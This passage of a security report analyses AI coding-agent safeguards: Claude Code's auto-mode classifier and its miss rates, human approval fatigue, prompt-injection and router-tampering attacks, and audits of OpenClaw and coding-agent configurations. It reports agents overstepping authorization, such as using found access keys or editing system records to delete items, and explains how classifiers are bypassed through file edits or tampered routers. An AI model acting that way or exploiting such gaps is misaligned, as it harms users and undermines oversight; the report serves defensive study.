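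The setting was artificial. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may have made them less careful than a developer protecting her company's database. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, but a competent attacker would try to make them look routine. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either reviewer in this study, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

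Anthropic sells the product and had a reason to hope for this result, but these weaknesses would have to be very large to reverse a gap of 75 percentage points. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger who doubts some of Anthropic's other claims, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. He also points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

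Data from real sessions show a similar pattern. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in their work or experience. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

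### What the auto mode classifier sees

In auto mode, the harness first applies the user's own rules. It then allows read-only actions and most edits to project files, and sends nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier. It ignores very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier. For a user with such a rule, switching from Manual to auto mode means the classifier checks commands that previously ran without a check.

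The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups, and the project's instruction file. Anthropic has the harness remove the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and remove tool results because injections arrive in them.

In the README scenario, the classifier would receive the developer's request to set up a Python project and the agent's command to download and run a program from an unfamiliar server, but not the planted passage. It would have to decide whether the request covers that command. But the limited view also hides useful information. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a particular job on a shared computer, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

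The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons at length about the same material and can overrule the first.

Auto mode treats the user's messages as evidence of consent. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, found that it allowed every call presented to it when the user's own message contained the instruction to make that call. This is reasonable when the user means what she writes, but if she pastes a stranger's text into the chat, auto mode may treat instructions in that text as hers. She can also forbid an action in a message, for example by telling the agent not to publish code. Anthropic warns that the classifier can lose track of such a limit when the harness shortens a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule where the limit must hold.

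When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. If she approves the prompted action, auto mode turns back on. Repeatedly blocked actions are therefore left to human reviewers, who did very badly in the study, although a user may read one rare prompt more carefully than the fiftieth in an hour. In a scripted run with nobody to ask, the harness refuses the action and the agent keeps working.

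The harness also refuses an action when Anthropic's server should have reviewed it but returns no verdict, which is safer than letting the action run. By contrast, if its sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it.

### The published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before the launch in March. A false alarm is a harmless action that the classifier blocks, and a miss is a dangerous one that it allows.

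| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorized, such as using an access key the agent happened to find. The second stage makes auto mode bearable, since a session with 250 tool calls would have about one false alarm instead of 21, but it also makes the classifier miss more dangerous actions.

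The 17% is uncertain because it represents about nine misses out of 52, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorize overwriting the project's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise use bypass mode, but arguably worse for those who carefully check every action.

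Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Apollo had kept secret, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

### Why an independent test found 81% misses

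Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher miss rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which tested auto mode in April 2026 on deliberately ambiguous requests. They wrote 128 prompts about four administrative chores: cancelling jobs on a shared computer, deleting old code branches, deleting stored files and restarting services. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel her old jobs when the list also contained colleagues' jobs with similar names. For each prompt, fixed rules determined which items the agent was allowed to touch.

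The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unsafe because they affected other items. Auto mode allowed 115 of these.

| Route | Unsafe actions | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits, which skip the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

File edits explain part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. The simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an item, it often edited the record instead, and auto mode allowed the edit as routine programming. Anthropic reasons that developers can review such edits afterwards in the version history. That works for source code but less well for a file that controls a running system. By November, the classifier checked edits to a list of protected files, including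 Claude Code's own settings, but still didn't check edits to ordinary project files.

Even without the file edits, the miss rate was 70%, and the choice of cases probably accounts for much of the remaining difference from Anthropic's result. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Because a person had noticed each one, many were probably more conspicuous than the cancellation of one wrong job among several similar ones. The classifier also raised more false alarms on the ambiguous tasks, where it blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it reviewed, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's everyday traffic.

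Ji and colleagues say that the two miss rates are not directly comparable and that the gap doesn't show a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. They used one model (Sonnet 4.6), simulated systems and a single run per prompt, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The test also had no attacker, so it measures how well auto mode interprets a vague request rather than how well it resists an injection.

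Auto mode had little practical benefit in this test. The agent completed 29.7% of tasks safely in bypass mode and 32.8% in auto mode, a difference of about four tasks out of 128. Nobody gave the same prompts to human reviewers. A user who knows which jobs are hers has information that the classifier lacks, but she would still have to read the prompt to use it.

### Commands that do more than their text shows

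Both kinds of reviewer usually judge a command by its text, which may not show everything the command will do. For example, a standard command to clear out old build files may delete only those files in one project but delete the source code in another, depending on a script that the command calls. Anthropic instructs the classifier to consider what a command does, and the classifier can take a script's contents into account if the agent wrote the script during the session, but it has no such record of a script that came with the project.

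In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an approver called Caper that runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper takes a snapshot of an isolated container, runs the command there without network access, and gives a reviewing model a short report of what the command changed and which protected files it read. If the reviewing model refuses the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

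The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems, including auto mode. On a benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the others. On a second benchmark of 102 tasks, in which the harm was hidden inside a tool, the rates were 7.8% for Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% for the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The researchers built the second benchmark around the weakness that Caper addresses, and ran each task once. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its results may differ from those of Anthropic's product.

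Willison has a similar worry about malicious packages whose instructions present them as a normal part of project setup. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could protect against them, and prefers to run agents in environments with no access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### Auto mode against injections

Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from a company called Trajectory Labs. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen beforehand, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

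This is weak evidence of how well auto mode works, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. In bypass mode, the average success rate per attempt against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Codex's automatic reviewer had more attacks to stop, since attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access. With automatic review, 5.83% succeeded. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

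The testers tuned the attacks on an older model, Opus 4.7, not on the classifier. None succeeded in 72 scenarios, but even for these attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 4% of scenarios. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that in August 2026 a researcher's attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in three or four of five runs. Five runs are too few to establish a general rate, but they show that some attacks can succeed.

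### What runs in 1,000 sessions

To compare the figures, suppose the agent attempts one dangerous shell command in each of 1,000 sessions, and no rule allows or forbids the command in advance.

| Reviewer and source of the rate | Commands blocked | Commands that run |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (bypass mode) | 0 | 1,000 |
| A person, average in the tester study | 136 | 864 |
| A person, early in a session | 170 | 830 |
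| A person, after 50 or more prompts | 50 | 950 |
| Auto mode, same commands as the testers | 890 | 110 |
| Auto mode, Anthropic's 52 overeager actions | 830 | 170 |
| Auto mode, ambiguous chores that reached the classifier | 297 | 703 |

Accept-edits mode still prompts for approval of most shell commands, so for those it gives the same result as Manual mode. But if the dangerous command deletes files inside the project, accept-edits mode usually runs it without a prompt, and all 1,000 go ahead. Don't-ask mode would run none of the 1,000, because no rule allows them.

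Only the tester study's rows compare people with auto mode on the same commands. No person has taken the test of ambiguous chores in the last row, so that row does not show how auto mode compares with a person.

The table's rates can also be combined for a mixed group of users. If a quarter of 1,000 sessions start in bypass mode, as in June 2026, and people review the rest as the testers did, 250 + 750 × 0.864 = 898 commands run. If everyone moves to auto mode, 110 commands of the same kind run. In practice, some of the 750 sessions would have had broad allow rules, so more than 898 commands would run before the change.

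Assuming one command per session can understate the risk of an attack, because an agent under an attacker's influence may try something else after a block. Three independent attempts with an 11% chance each would succeed at least once about 30% of the time, though similar attempts tend to fail together. The pause after three blocks limits repeated attempts only if the person then prompted refuses.

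### The change of default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for Team customers, who had to turn it on. By 10 July, all users could choose it. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen something else. It stayed opt-in for enterprise customers and for developers using Claude through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, which gave administrators time to review the change. Later versions made it the default on every plan, except in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for the US health-privacy law HIPAA, where sessions start in Manual mode.

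Whether the switch made a user safer depends on what they did before. Users who approved everything by reflex gained a reviewer that catches far more than they did, but those who read every prompt carefully may have lost protection without making any decision. Auto mode would make the greatest difference to users who had set bypass mode as their personal default, but they gained nothing automatically, because Anthropic leaves such settings alone and only asks once, on some plans, whether to change them.

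Even with auto mode as the default, Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A company can do this without going back to prompts for everything. For example, it can add a rule that requires approval before every release to production, which keeps the prompt rare enough for someone to read it.

### When the reviewer depends on the attacker

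All of these modes depend on the harness receiving what the model wrote. Some developers reach their models through a router, a service that passes requests to several AI providers under one account. A malicious router can change the model's reply before it reaches the harness and add an action the model didn't write. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which 9 of 428 routers inserted malicious tool calls.

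Fu and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with their own router, which tampered with replies. They tried each of 400 harmful actions in three programming tasks. Across ten of the agents' built-in configurations, including auto mode and the automatic reviewers of other products, the agents blocked none of the tampered actions.

This result is consistent with the 89% in the tester study. The automatic reviewers sent their requests through the same router, so the attacker controlled the path to both the reviewer and the agent. Claude Code's plan mode failed because, according to Fu and colleagues, its read-only rule was an instruction to the model, and the router added the action after the model had replied. They did not test Manual mode, to keep human decisions out of the experiment. In that mode, a person would at least have received a prompt, but the tester study gives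 little reason to rely on that person's answer.

A reviewing model connected directly to its provider blocked only 39% to 64% of the tampered actions, depending on the model and on how well the router disguised the change. An allowlist of internet domains and software packages blocked only 31% to 44%. Both protections worked better than the built-in modes because the router could not alter their decisions.

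An assessor should therefore find out which companies' servers carry the model's replies, and whether the reviewer's verdicts pass through the same servers. If they do, the reviewer may still catch the agent's mistakes and some injections from web pages, but it offers no protection against whoever runs those servers. In either case, a sandbox on the developer's machine limits what a tampered command can reach.

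## Auditing many deployments at once

The inventory of the Linux laptop needed an assessor with access to the machine. Researchers use configuration audits to find out what operators in general enable. Some researchers read published settings files, and others scan the internet for running systems. The results can look contradictory. One audit of published files found no deployment with a sandbox, while another found a security problem in only 15% of setups.

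### What settings files and scans reveal

Developers often store an agent's settings file alongside their code on a public site such as GitHub. A researcher can search the site for the file's name, download the matches and use a program to check particular settings in each. This reveals choices that are hard to detect from outside a running machine, such as whether a sandbox is on, but not whether any machine has loaded the file or whether settings stored elsewhere override it.

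An internet scan examines running systems by contacting a huge number of internet addresses and identifying products from their responses, such as the title of a web page. Sending a request without a password then shows whether a deployment requires one. But a scan may not show whether an OpenClaw gateway runs its tools in a sandbox, because the gateway can respond the same way in either case.

| | Published settings files | Internet scan |
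|---|---|---|
| What the researcher counts | Files or code repositories | Services that answer at an internet address |
| Protections visible | Sandbox, command rules and authentication, if the file sets them | Authentication, and sometimes the software version |
| Main blind spot | Personal and company-wide settings, and whether anyone uses the file | Everything behind the gateway, and machines that accept no outside connections |
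| Who is over-represented | People who publish their configurations | People who run agents on rented servers |

Both methods would probably miss the developer in the README scenario. Her personal settings file is in her home folder, not in a public repository, and her laptop accepts no connections from strangers. The attack still reaches her because her agent fetches the planted text itself.

### The survey of OpenClaw files

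After testing their worm, Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how many operators had enabled the protections that could stop it. On 27 April 2026 they collected every copy of openclaw.json, OpenClaw's main settings file, that was publicly indexed on GitHub. They found 104 files in 88 repositories: 49 templates, 36 backups of configurations users had once run, 14 active deployments and 5 files in the wrong format. After they removed duplicates and files their program couldn't parse, 82 remained.

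The table shows how many files set each control. The "other files" row is the total minus the three groups that the researchers list separately. These files are probably templates.

| Kind of file | Files | Execution control | Sandbox | Gateway authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 (81%) |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 (14%) |
| Community templates for Docker | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 (86%) |
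| Other files | 25 | 2 | 0 | 14 (56%) |
| All parsed files | 82 | 3 (4%) | 0 | 51 (62%) |

"Execution control" means a restriction on shell commands, such as an allowlist. Three files had one, and none of them was a backup or an active deployment.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that operators protect the wrong boundary. Most of the backups have settings that control who may connect to the agent, but the worm arrives in a session that has already passed that check. The researchers believe the people behind the 29 backups with only authentication had paid attention to security but were still vulnerable.

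The settings may not show how careful operators were, because a set-up program that turned on authentication automatically would leave the same line in the file as an operator who chose to turn it on. The figure for active deployments may also be low because people who publish a configuration have good reason to keep anything related to passwords in a separate, private place. The gap between 81% and 14% is too large to be chance, but the survey doesn't show which group protects its gateways better in practice.

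The researchers also examined 393 templates for SOUL.md, the file that gives an OpenClaw agent its personality and values, from the two largest community collections. Of these, 177 (45%) contained some security language, such as an instruction never to log access keys, and 216 (55%) contained none. Zhang and colleagues report in one place that no template told the agent to protect its own configuration files from changes requested by other agents, and in another that "fewer than 5" did.

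Neither collection included an openclaw.json file, so installing one of these templates adds no enforced controls. Users may still have turned on a sandbox separately, so the templates are better evidence of what the community shares than of how its members run their agents.

### How much a count of zero allows

A count of zero in a small sample is compatible with a fair number of sandboxes in the population. The calculation for the 129 browser scenarios applies here too. If *a* is the share of all comparable configurations with the sandbox on and *n* is the size of a random sample, the upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval is

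*a* = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

| Sample | Files with a sandbox | Upper limit for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| Active deployments | 0 of 14 | 23% |
| User backups | 0 of 36 | 9.7% |
| Both groups together | 0 of 50 | 7.1% |
| All parsed files | 0 of 82 | 4.4% |

The 14 active deployments are closest to what an assessor wants to know about, and for them the true share could be almost one in four. The last row has the narrowest range, but it includes templates that perhaps nobody runs.

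These limits assume that the audit detects every sandbox that is on. If it detects only a share *r* of them, a result of 0 out of 36 limits *a* × *r* to 9.7%. The true share *a* could then be as high as 19% if the audit misses half of all sandboxes, and the result places no limit on *a* if the audit can't detect any. That may have happened here because of the setting names the researchers searched for.

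### The setting names in the search

Zhang and colleagues looked for sandboxes by checking for a setting called "tools.sandbox". But according to OpenClaw's documentation, operators turn the sandbox on for all agents under "agents.defaults.sandbox", or for a single agent in its entry in the list of agents.

The researchers tested version 2026.3.12. OpenClaw used these names in its documentation for version 2026.3.2 and was still using them on 15 March 2026, so the switch very probably had the same name in the version tested. In the documentation, "tools.sandbox" refers to a policy on which tools the agent may use inside a sandbox. Someone could therefore turn the sandbox on exactly as the documentation describes without writing the setting that the researchers list.

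The survey's count of zero may therefore mean that nobody used a sandbox, or only that nobody used that setting name. The researchers seem to have known the correct setting, because they give the same name in their attack experiments, where the sandbox kept the worm from reaching the host's files. The name in the paper could be shorthand for a longer one. But even if they configured the sandbox correctly by hand, their search program could still have looked in the wrong place.

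The search for execution controls has a similar gap. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, in a copy from ten days before the survey, describes two layers of policy on shell commands, one in openclaw.json and the other in exec-approvals.json, which can hold the command allowlist. Commands run without approval only if both layers permit it, so restrictions in exec-approvals.json are effective, but a search of openclaw.json would miss them.

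Low adoption is still plausible, because both protections are opt-in. OpenClaw's *Configuration*, a reference page for the settings, still listed the sandbox as off by default in September 2026. But this only infers adoption from the defaults, and the survey was supposed to provide independent evidence of what operators do. Until someone repeats the search with the documented names, the claim that no observed deployment had a sandbox should carry a warning. The 62% for gateway authentication is more reliable, because the search found 51 matches, so the name it used must appear in real files.

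A researcher can catch this kind of mistake with a positive control. Before searching other people's files, she turns the sandbox on in a test installation, uses a harmless command to check that it works, and runs the search program on the resulting file. If the program reports no sandbox, the error is in the program.

Even with the right name, a search that checks only whether the setting is present would not show which mode is set. OpenClaw offers three sandbox modes: off, on for every session, or on for every session except the agent's main one, so a file can contain a sandbox section and leave the sandbox off. The partial mode covers the shared channels in which the worm spreads, because group chats never count as the main session, but it leaves the owner's own conversation running on the host.

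Audits that count sandboxes should also report what access each sandbox has to the agent's real workspace, because write access could let the worm persist. By default, OpenClaw gives the sandbox a separate workspace, but the operator can mount the real one as read-only or writable.

### Whether files on GitHub represent running systems

The confidence limits also assume a random sample, which a GitHub search doesn't provide. Citing the project's own telemetry, Zhang and colleagues report more than 40,000 active OpenClaw instances in April 2026. The 14 active deployments are about one in 2,900 of these, and their owners had all published their settings, deliberately or by accident.

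It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Companies with security staff are likely to keep their configurations private, which would make public files look worse than average. But people who back up their settings in a repository may be more careful than those who install an agent and forget about it. Enthusiasts who like to experiment probably publish more than either group.

A backup also shows only how the agent was configured when the backup was saved. The operator may have turned on a sandbox since then, or may have relaxed a strict configuration to get some work done.

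Some protections don't appear in openclaw.json. An operator can run all of OpenClaw in a virtual machine or on a spare computer, and the file would look the same as on a laptop full of private data. The survey records no sandbox for any of the seven Docker templates, for example, but a template for running OpenClaw in Docker may put the whole agent inside a container, which would protect the host machine.

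A better sample would come from operators who agree to take part. OpenClaw has a command that prints the sandbox mode, mounted folders and tool policy in force. A researcher could ask a few hundred operators to run it and send in the output, which would avoid both the naming problem and the doubt about whether anyone uses the file. Volunteers may be more careful than average, so the researcher would also need some information about the people who declined.

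### A scan of 3,171 repositories

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) audited a much larger set of files from several coding agents. Here, "harness" means the configuration around a model, including its instruction files, skills, permission settings and tool connections, rather than the software that runs the tool calls.

The audit started with 9,295 candidate repositories found through GitHub topics, curated lists, plugin marketplaces and mentions of configuration files. It excluded those with no agent configuration, those with only instruction files, and others with very little content. This left 2,660 setups that combined at least two kinds of component and 511 collections of skills, for a total of 3,171 repositories. The scan records date from 6 September 2026.

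The scanner applied fixed rules to each file. It started with 31 candidate rules, and the researchers kept the six that gave the most consistent results. Three of the six concern security:

| Finding | Setups affected, out of 2,660 | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A tool server with no fixed version | 260 (9.8%) | The agent may run a new, compromised release without any change to its settings |
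| A broad permission to run commands | 67 (2.5%) | The agent can run almost anything without a prompt |
| A skill that approves a broad set of tools in advance | 101 (3.8%) | Using the skill removes prompts that the user would otherwise get |
| Any of the three | 409 (15.4%) | |

The first finding is that 24.5% of the 1,063 setups with any Model Context Protocol (MCP) configuration named a server's package without giving a version number. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When the settings file gives no version, the agent's machine may download whichever one is newest.

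The other three rules concern missing descriptions and formatting errors. Including them raises the share of affected setups to 17.9%, but they have little to do with how easily someone could attack the agent.

Kapner and colleagues checked the scanner with a second program that downloaded the flagged repositories again and applied the same rules separately. A language model judged disputed cases, and one of the researchers reviewed the findings by hand, agreeing with 93.3% of the recorded labels overall but only 70.7% of those the model had judged. For the disputed cases, kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.23. These disputes hardly affect the total for all six rules, which is 17.8% if every disputed finding is rejected and 18.3% if every one is accepted.

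A mistake in both programs had a comparable effect. The programs treated permission to use "find", a standard program for locating files, as permission to run anything, because "find" can launch other programs. Claude Code's documentation excludes that use from the permission, so the programs reported exposures that didn't exist. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. The second program hadn't caught it because the same team wrote both programs with the same misunderstanding, which the team discovered only by reading the documentation. An equivalent mistake in the OpenClaw survey would cause it to miss protections that exist.

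### Why the two audits seem to disagree

In Zhang and colleagues' OpenClaw survey, every backup and active deployment lacked both a sandbox and execution controls. Kapner and colleagues found a security exposure in only 15.4% of coding-agent setups. Zhang and colleagues counted files that lacked a protection, while Kapner and colleagues counted files that contained a risky declaration, so the difference does not necessarily mean that coding-agent users are more careful than OpenClaw users.

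Four invented setups show how much this matters. Assume that each audit recognises the settings it is looking for.

| Invented setup | Result when counting missing protections | Result when counting risky declarations |
|---|---|---|
| No security settings at all | No sandbox, no execution control | No exposure |
| Sandbox on, tool server without a fixed version | Sandbox present | Exposure |
| No sandbox, any Python command permitted | No sandbox, no execution control | Exposure |
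| Sandbox on, all versions fixed, narrow permissions | Sandbox present | No exposure |

The first setup is the most important because operators get it by keeping the defaults. The OpenClaw survey counts it as unprotected, but the repository scan finds no problem with it. None of the scan's six rules tests whether a sandbox is on, so the 84.6% of setups in which it found no security exposure may include many where planted text could do serious damage.

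An attack would not necessarily succeed against every setup in the 15.4%. Most of that figure comes from tool servers without fixed versions, which matter only if someone compromises the package or publishes a bad release. The two findings about advance approval affect 165 setups (6.2%), and even in those the permission may have no effect. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, ignores very broad allow rules.

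The rate also depends on the denominator. Kapner and colleagues excluded 1,633 repositories that contained only instruction files, which cannot have any of the three security exposures. Including them would lower the rate from 15.4% to about 9.5% (409 of 4,293). Excluding them is reasonable when the goal is to find setups to fix, but a headline about "agent repositories" should specify which ones it covers.

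Public repositories also miss most personal choices. According to Anthropic's figures from June 2026, about 48% of Claude Code's command-line users had a rule allowing every shell command or an interpreter. In the repository scan, 2.5% of all setups had a comparable permission, as did 12.6% of those with any settings or hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points). The populations differ, but most of the gap is probably because people save such rules in personal files that they don't publish. Vendors can count these rules through telemetry, but outsiders see only what vendors choose to report.

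### Services that answer on the internet

The largest academic scan, reported in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, covers the software that runs language models rather than agents. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, to look for 15 products. On 20 April 2025 they found 320,102 publicly reachable services.

| Type of product | Services found | Largest product in the group |
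|---|---|---|
| Servers that make models available to other programs | 159,554 | Ollama, 155,423 |
| Chat and other user interfaces | 118,569 | Open WebUI, 37,242 |
| Tools for developers | 29,057 | Jupyter Notebook, 24,531 |
| Engines that run models | 12,922 | vLLM, 6,077 |

Almost half of the total is Ollama, which people use to run models on their own computers. The 15 products do not include OpenClaw, and some of them have many uses besides language models. Jupyter Notebook, for example, is a general environment for running Python code, and the search identified it by its name on the page.

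There are probably fewer operators than services. Open WebUI often runs alongside Ollama, so one machine can appear twice. Cloudflare and Akamai, which relay traffic for other companies' websites, are among the organisations hosting the most services, and some of their addresses may lead to the same system.

Hou and colleagues didn't test all 320,102 services for authentication. They compiled 158 requests from the products' documentation, covering tasks from generating text to deleting models, and sent them to samples chosen to give a margin of error of five percentage points with 95% confidence. The standard formula for such a sample is

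*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

and small groups need fewer. The researchers report widespread access without authentication, including to critical operations. The total of 320,102 is therefore a count of services that FOFA had found, while the conclusions about authentication come from much smaller samples.

Researchers disagree about how far Ollama's defaults explain these results. Hou and colleagues write that Ollama exposes its interface publicly by default, without authentication. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) write in *InferD* that it accepts connections only from the same machine by default, and that its documented set-up for several users opens it to the network. If they are right, a typical exposed server belongs to someone who followed the instructions for sharing it but didn't add the firewall or password that the software leaves to the operator. A scan cannot show whether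 the operator changed the default settings.

### From reachable to exploitable

A service that answers a scan is exposed, but an attacker needs more than an answer. For an agent's gateway, an assessor would have to establish four further facts:

- The service is a real agent, and not a decoy or an unused test installation.
- It accepts instructions from a stranger, either without a password or through a flaw in the password check.
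- The agent behind it has tools that can do harm.
- Neither the sandbox nor the command restrictions nor the model itself prevents that harm.

A scan can often establish the second fact by sending a harmless request. The third and fourth usually require instructing the agent to do something, which researchers shouldn't do on other people's machines. Most published scans therefore report only exposure, or exposure without authentication.

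Products also differ in what they let a stranger do. An open model server lets him use the owner's computing power and perhaps delete or copy the models. An open agent gateway may let him send messages in the owner's name or run commands. Of the 158 requests that Hou and colleagues compiled, some only read a version number, while others upload files or control running programs. A single percentage for "unauthenticated access" can therefore combine trivial and serious problems.

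Attackers look for such services. Hammouchi and Lenzini built a decoy that imitates 14 AI services, including OpenClaw's gateway, without running a model or executing anything it receives. It had recorded 24,192 requests by the time of their analysis. Three sources used another product's feature for testing tool connections to send a program designed to steal cloud credentials. The decoy recorded no sessions in which an attacker made a series of tool calls. The researchers ran it briefly from one location and treat the results as a test of the decoy rather than a measurement of attacks.

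Decoys can also distort scans, because a scanner may count one as a real deployment if it imitates OpenClaw well enough to fool an attacker. The code for one such decoy is public. A few decoys would make no real difference to a count in the tens of thousands, but a large research network of them might.

### Counts that differ more than tenfold

The security company SecurityScorecard reported 40,214 exposed OpenClaw instances. Hammouchi and Lenzini cite an industry scan that found about one million exposed AI endpoints. The two figures cover different populations, so they don't conflict.

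| Count | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 40,000 | Active OpenClaw instances, April 2026 | The project's telemetry, cited by academic researchers |
| 40,214 | OpenClaw instances reachable from the internet | A security vendor |
| 320,102 | Services from 15 products, without OpenClaw, April 2025 | Academic researchers using a commercial search engine |
| About 1,000,000 | AI endpoints of many kinds | An industry scan, cited by academic researchers |

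The larger totals include model servers, chat interfaces and developer tools as well as agents. They may also use different units. An "endpoint" can mean a server or a single function on it, and one server may offer dozens of functions. The dates matter too, because the academic scan is from April 2025 and people have installed a great deal of AI software since then.

The two OpenClaw figures are similar, but they don't confirm each other because they measure different things. If both were complete counts from the same time, nearly every active OpenClaw instance would accept connections from the internet, which is unlikely because many people run the program at home. More likely, the telemetry misses some instances or the scan counts some more than once, so dividing one figure by the other would not give a meaningful share of exposed agents.

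High counts make security vendors' products more attractive, so there is reason to check whether a vendor explains how it recognised the software being counted, removed duplicates and tested for authentication. Vendor counts shouldn't be dismissed, though, since they often come from better scanning equipment than universities have. An academic count based on a commercial search engine needs the same checks, because the researchers didn't run the underlying scan themselves.

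### A checklist for reading a configuration audit

1. *Unit.* Find out whether the audit counts files, repositories, addresses, services or people. One operator may account for several of any of these except the last.
2. *Selection.* Look at how each item got into the sample and what the researchers removed. If they searched public repositories, expect few company configurations and few personal settings.
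3. *Version and names.* Compare the settings that the researchers searched for with the documentation for the version they studied. Be most suspicious of a zero, and look for a test on a file in which the protection was known to be on.
4. *Other locations.* Check whether an operator could have set the same protection in another file, in managed settings or outside the agent altogether.
5. *The untouched default.* Work out how the audit would classify an installation that nobody has configured. This shows whether it counts missing protections or risky additions.
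6. *Effect.* Ask whether anyone confirmed that the setting worked on a running system. A sandbox that fails to start and a permission that the harness ignores both look normal in a file.
7. *Denominator and uncertainty.* Recalculate the rate for the deployments that could have had the problem. For a zero in a sample of *n*, the upper limit is roughly 3.7/*n* when *n* is large.
8. *Depth of a scan.* Separate services that answered from those that accepted a request without a password, and both from those on which a stranger could have caused harm.
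9. *Date and source.* Note when the researchers collected the data, which product versions were current, and whether the organisation that published the count sells protection against the problem.

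## Why protections stay off and what changing the default does

Configuration audits show how many protections operators leave off, but rarely why. Some operators have tried a protection and given up on it, and others don't know it exists. A vendor needs to know which is more common, because better approval prompts might win back people who gave up, but only a different default will reach people who never open the settings.

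### Time and faulty controls

Zhang and colleagues searched OpenClaw's bug reports for reasons that protections stay off. They found 14 reports of failures in its command approval system, all from February to April 2026. One operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals, and downgraded. Other reports describe controls that didn't work. In one, permanently approving a single harmless command also approved the shell itself, which defeated the mechanism. In another, a security setting had no effect in version 2026.3.31.

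Answering approval prompts for 20 to 30 minutes a day takes about 77 to 115 hours over 230 working days. If the operator values an hour at $60, that costs $4,600 to $6,900 a year. If a successful attack would cost $50,000, the approvals are worth the money only if they lower the yearly chance of an attack by about 9 to 14 percentage points. Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. For an operator who did no better, an attack would have to be at least 68% likely in any year to justify spending even $4,600. Giving up on the prompts may therefore have been sensible. This argument doesn't apply to a sandbox, which needs upkeep but not approval of every command.

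People who report a bug in a control have tried it, so we can learn little from their reports about people who haven't. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) gives another reason protections stay off. Drawing on his experience as Microsoft's director of identity security, Weinert writes that many organisations have no IT team and many don't know what protections are available to them. This probably applies to agents too, since anyone can install one at home.

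### Lost function and false alarms

A protection can also block legitimate work. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) measured this effect for a checker that sits between a model and its tools. Fixed rules decide the clear cases. A set of patterns and a small classifier examine other actions, and a separate language model judges those that need more context and can refer doubtful ones to a person.

Fokou, an independent researcher, bypassed the agent's model and sent actions directly to the checker, as if an attacker already controlled the model completely. The test had 280 harmful actions and 50 ordinary ones, such as writing files and installing packages.

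| Setting | Harmful actions blocked | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
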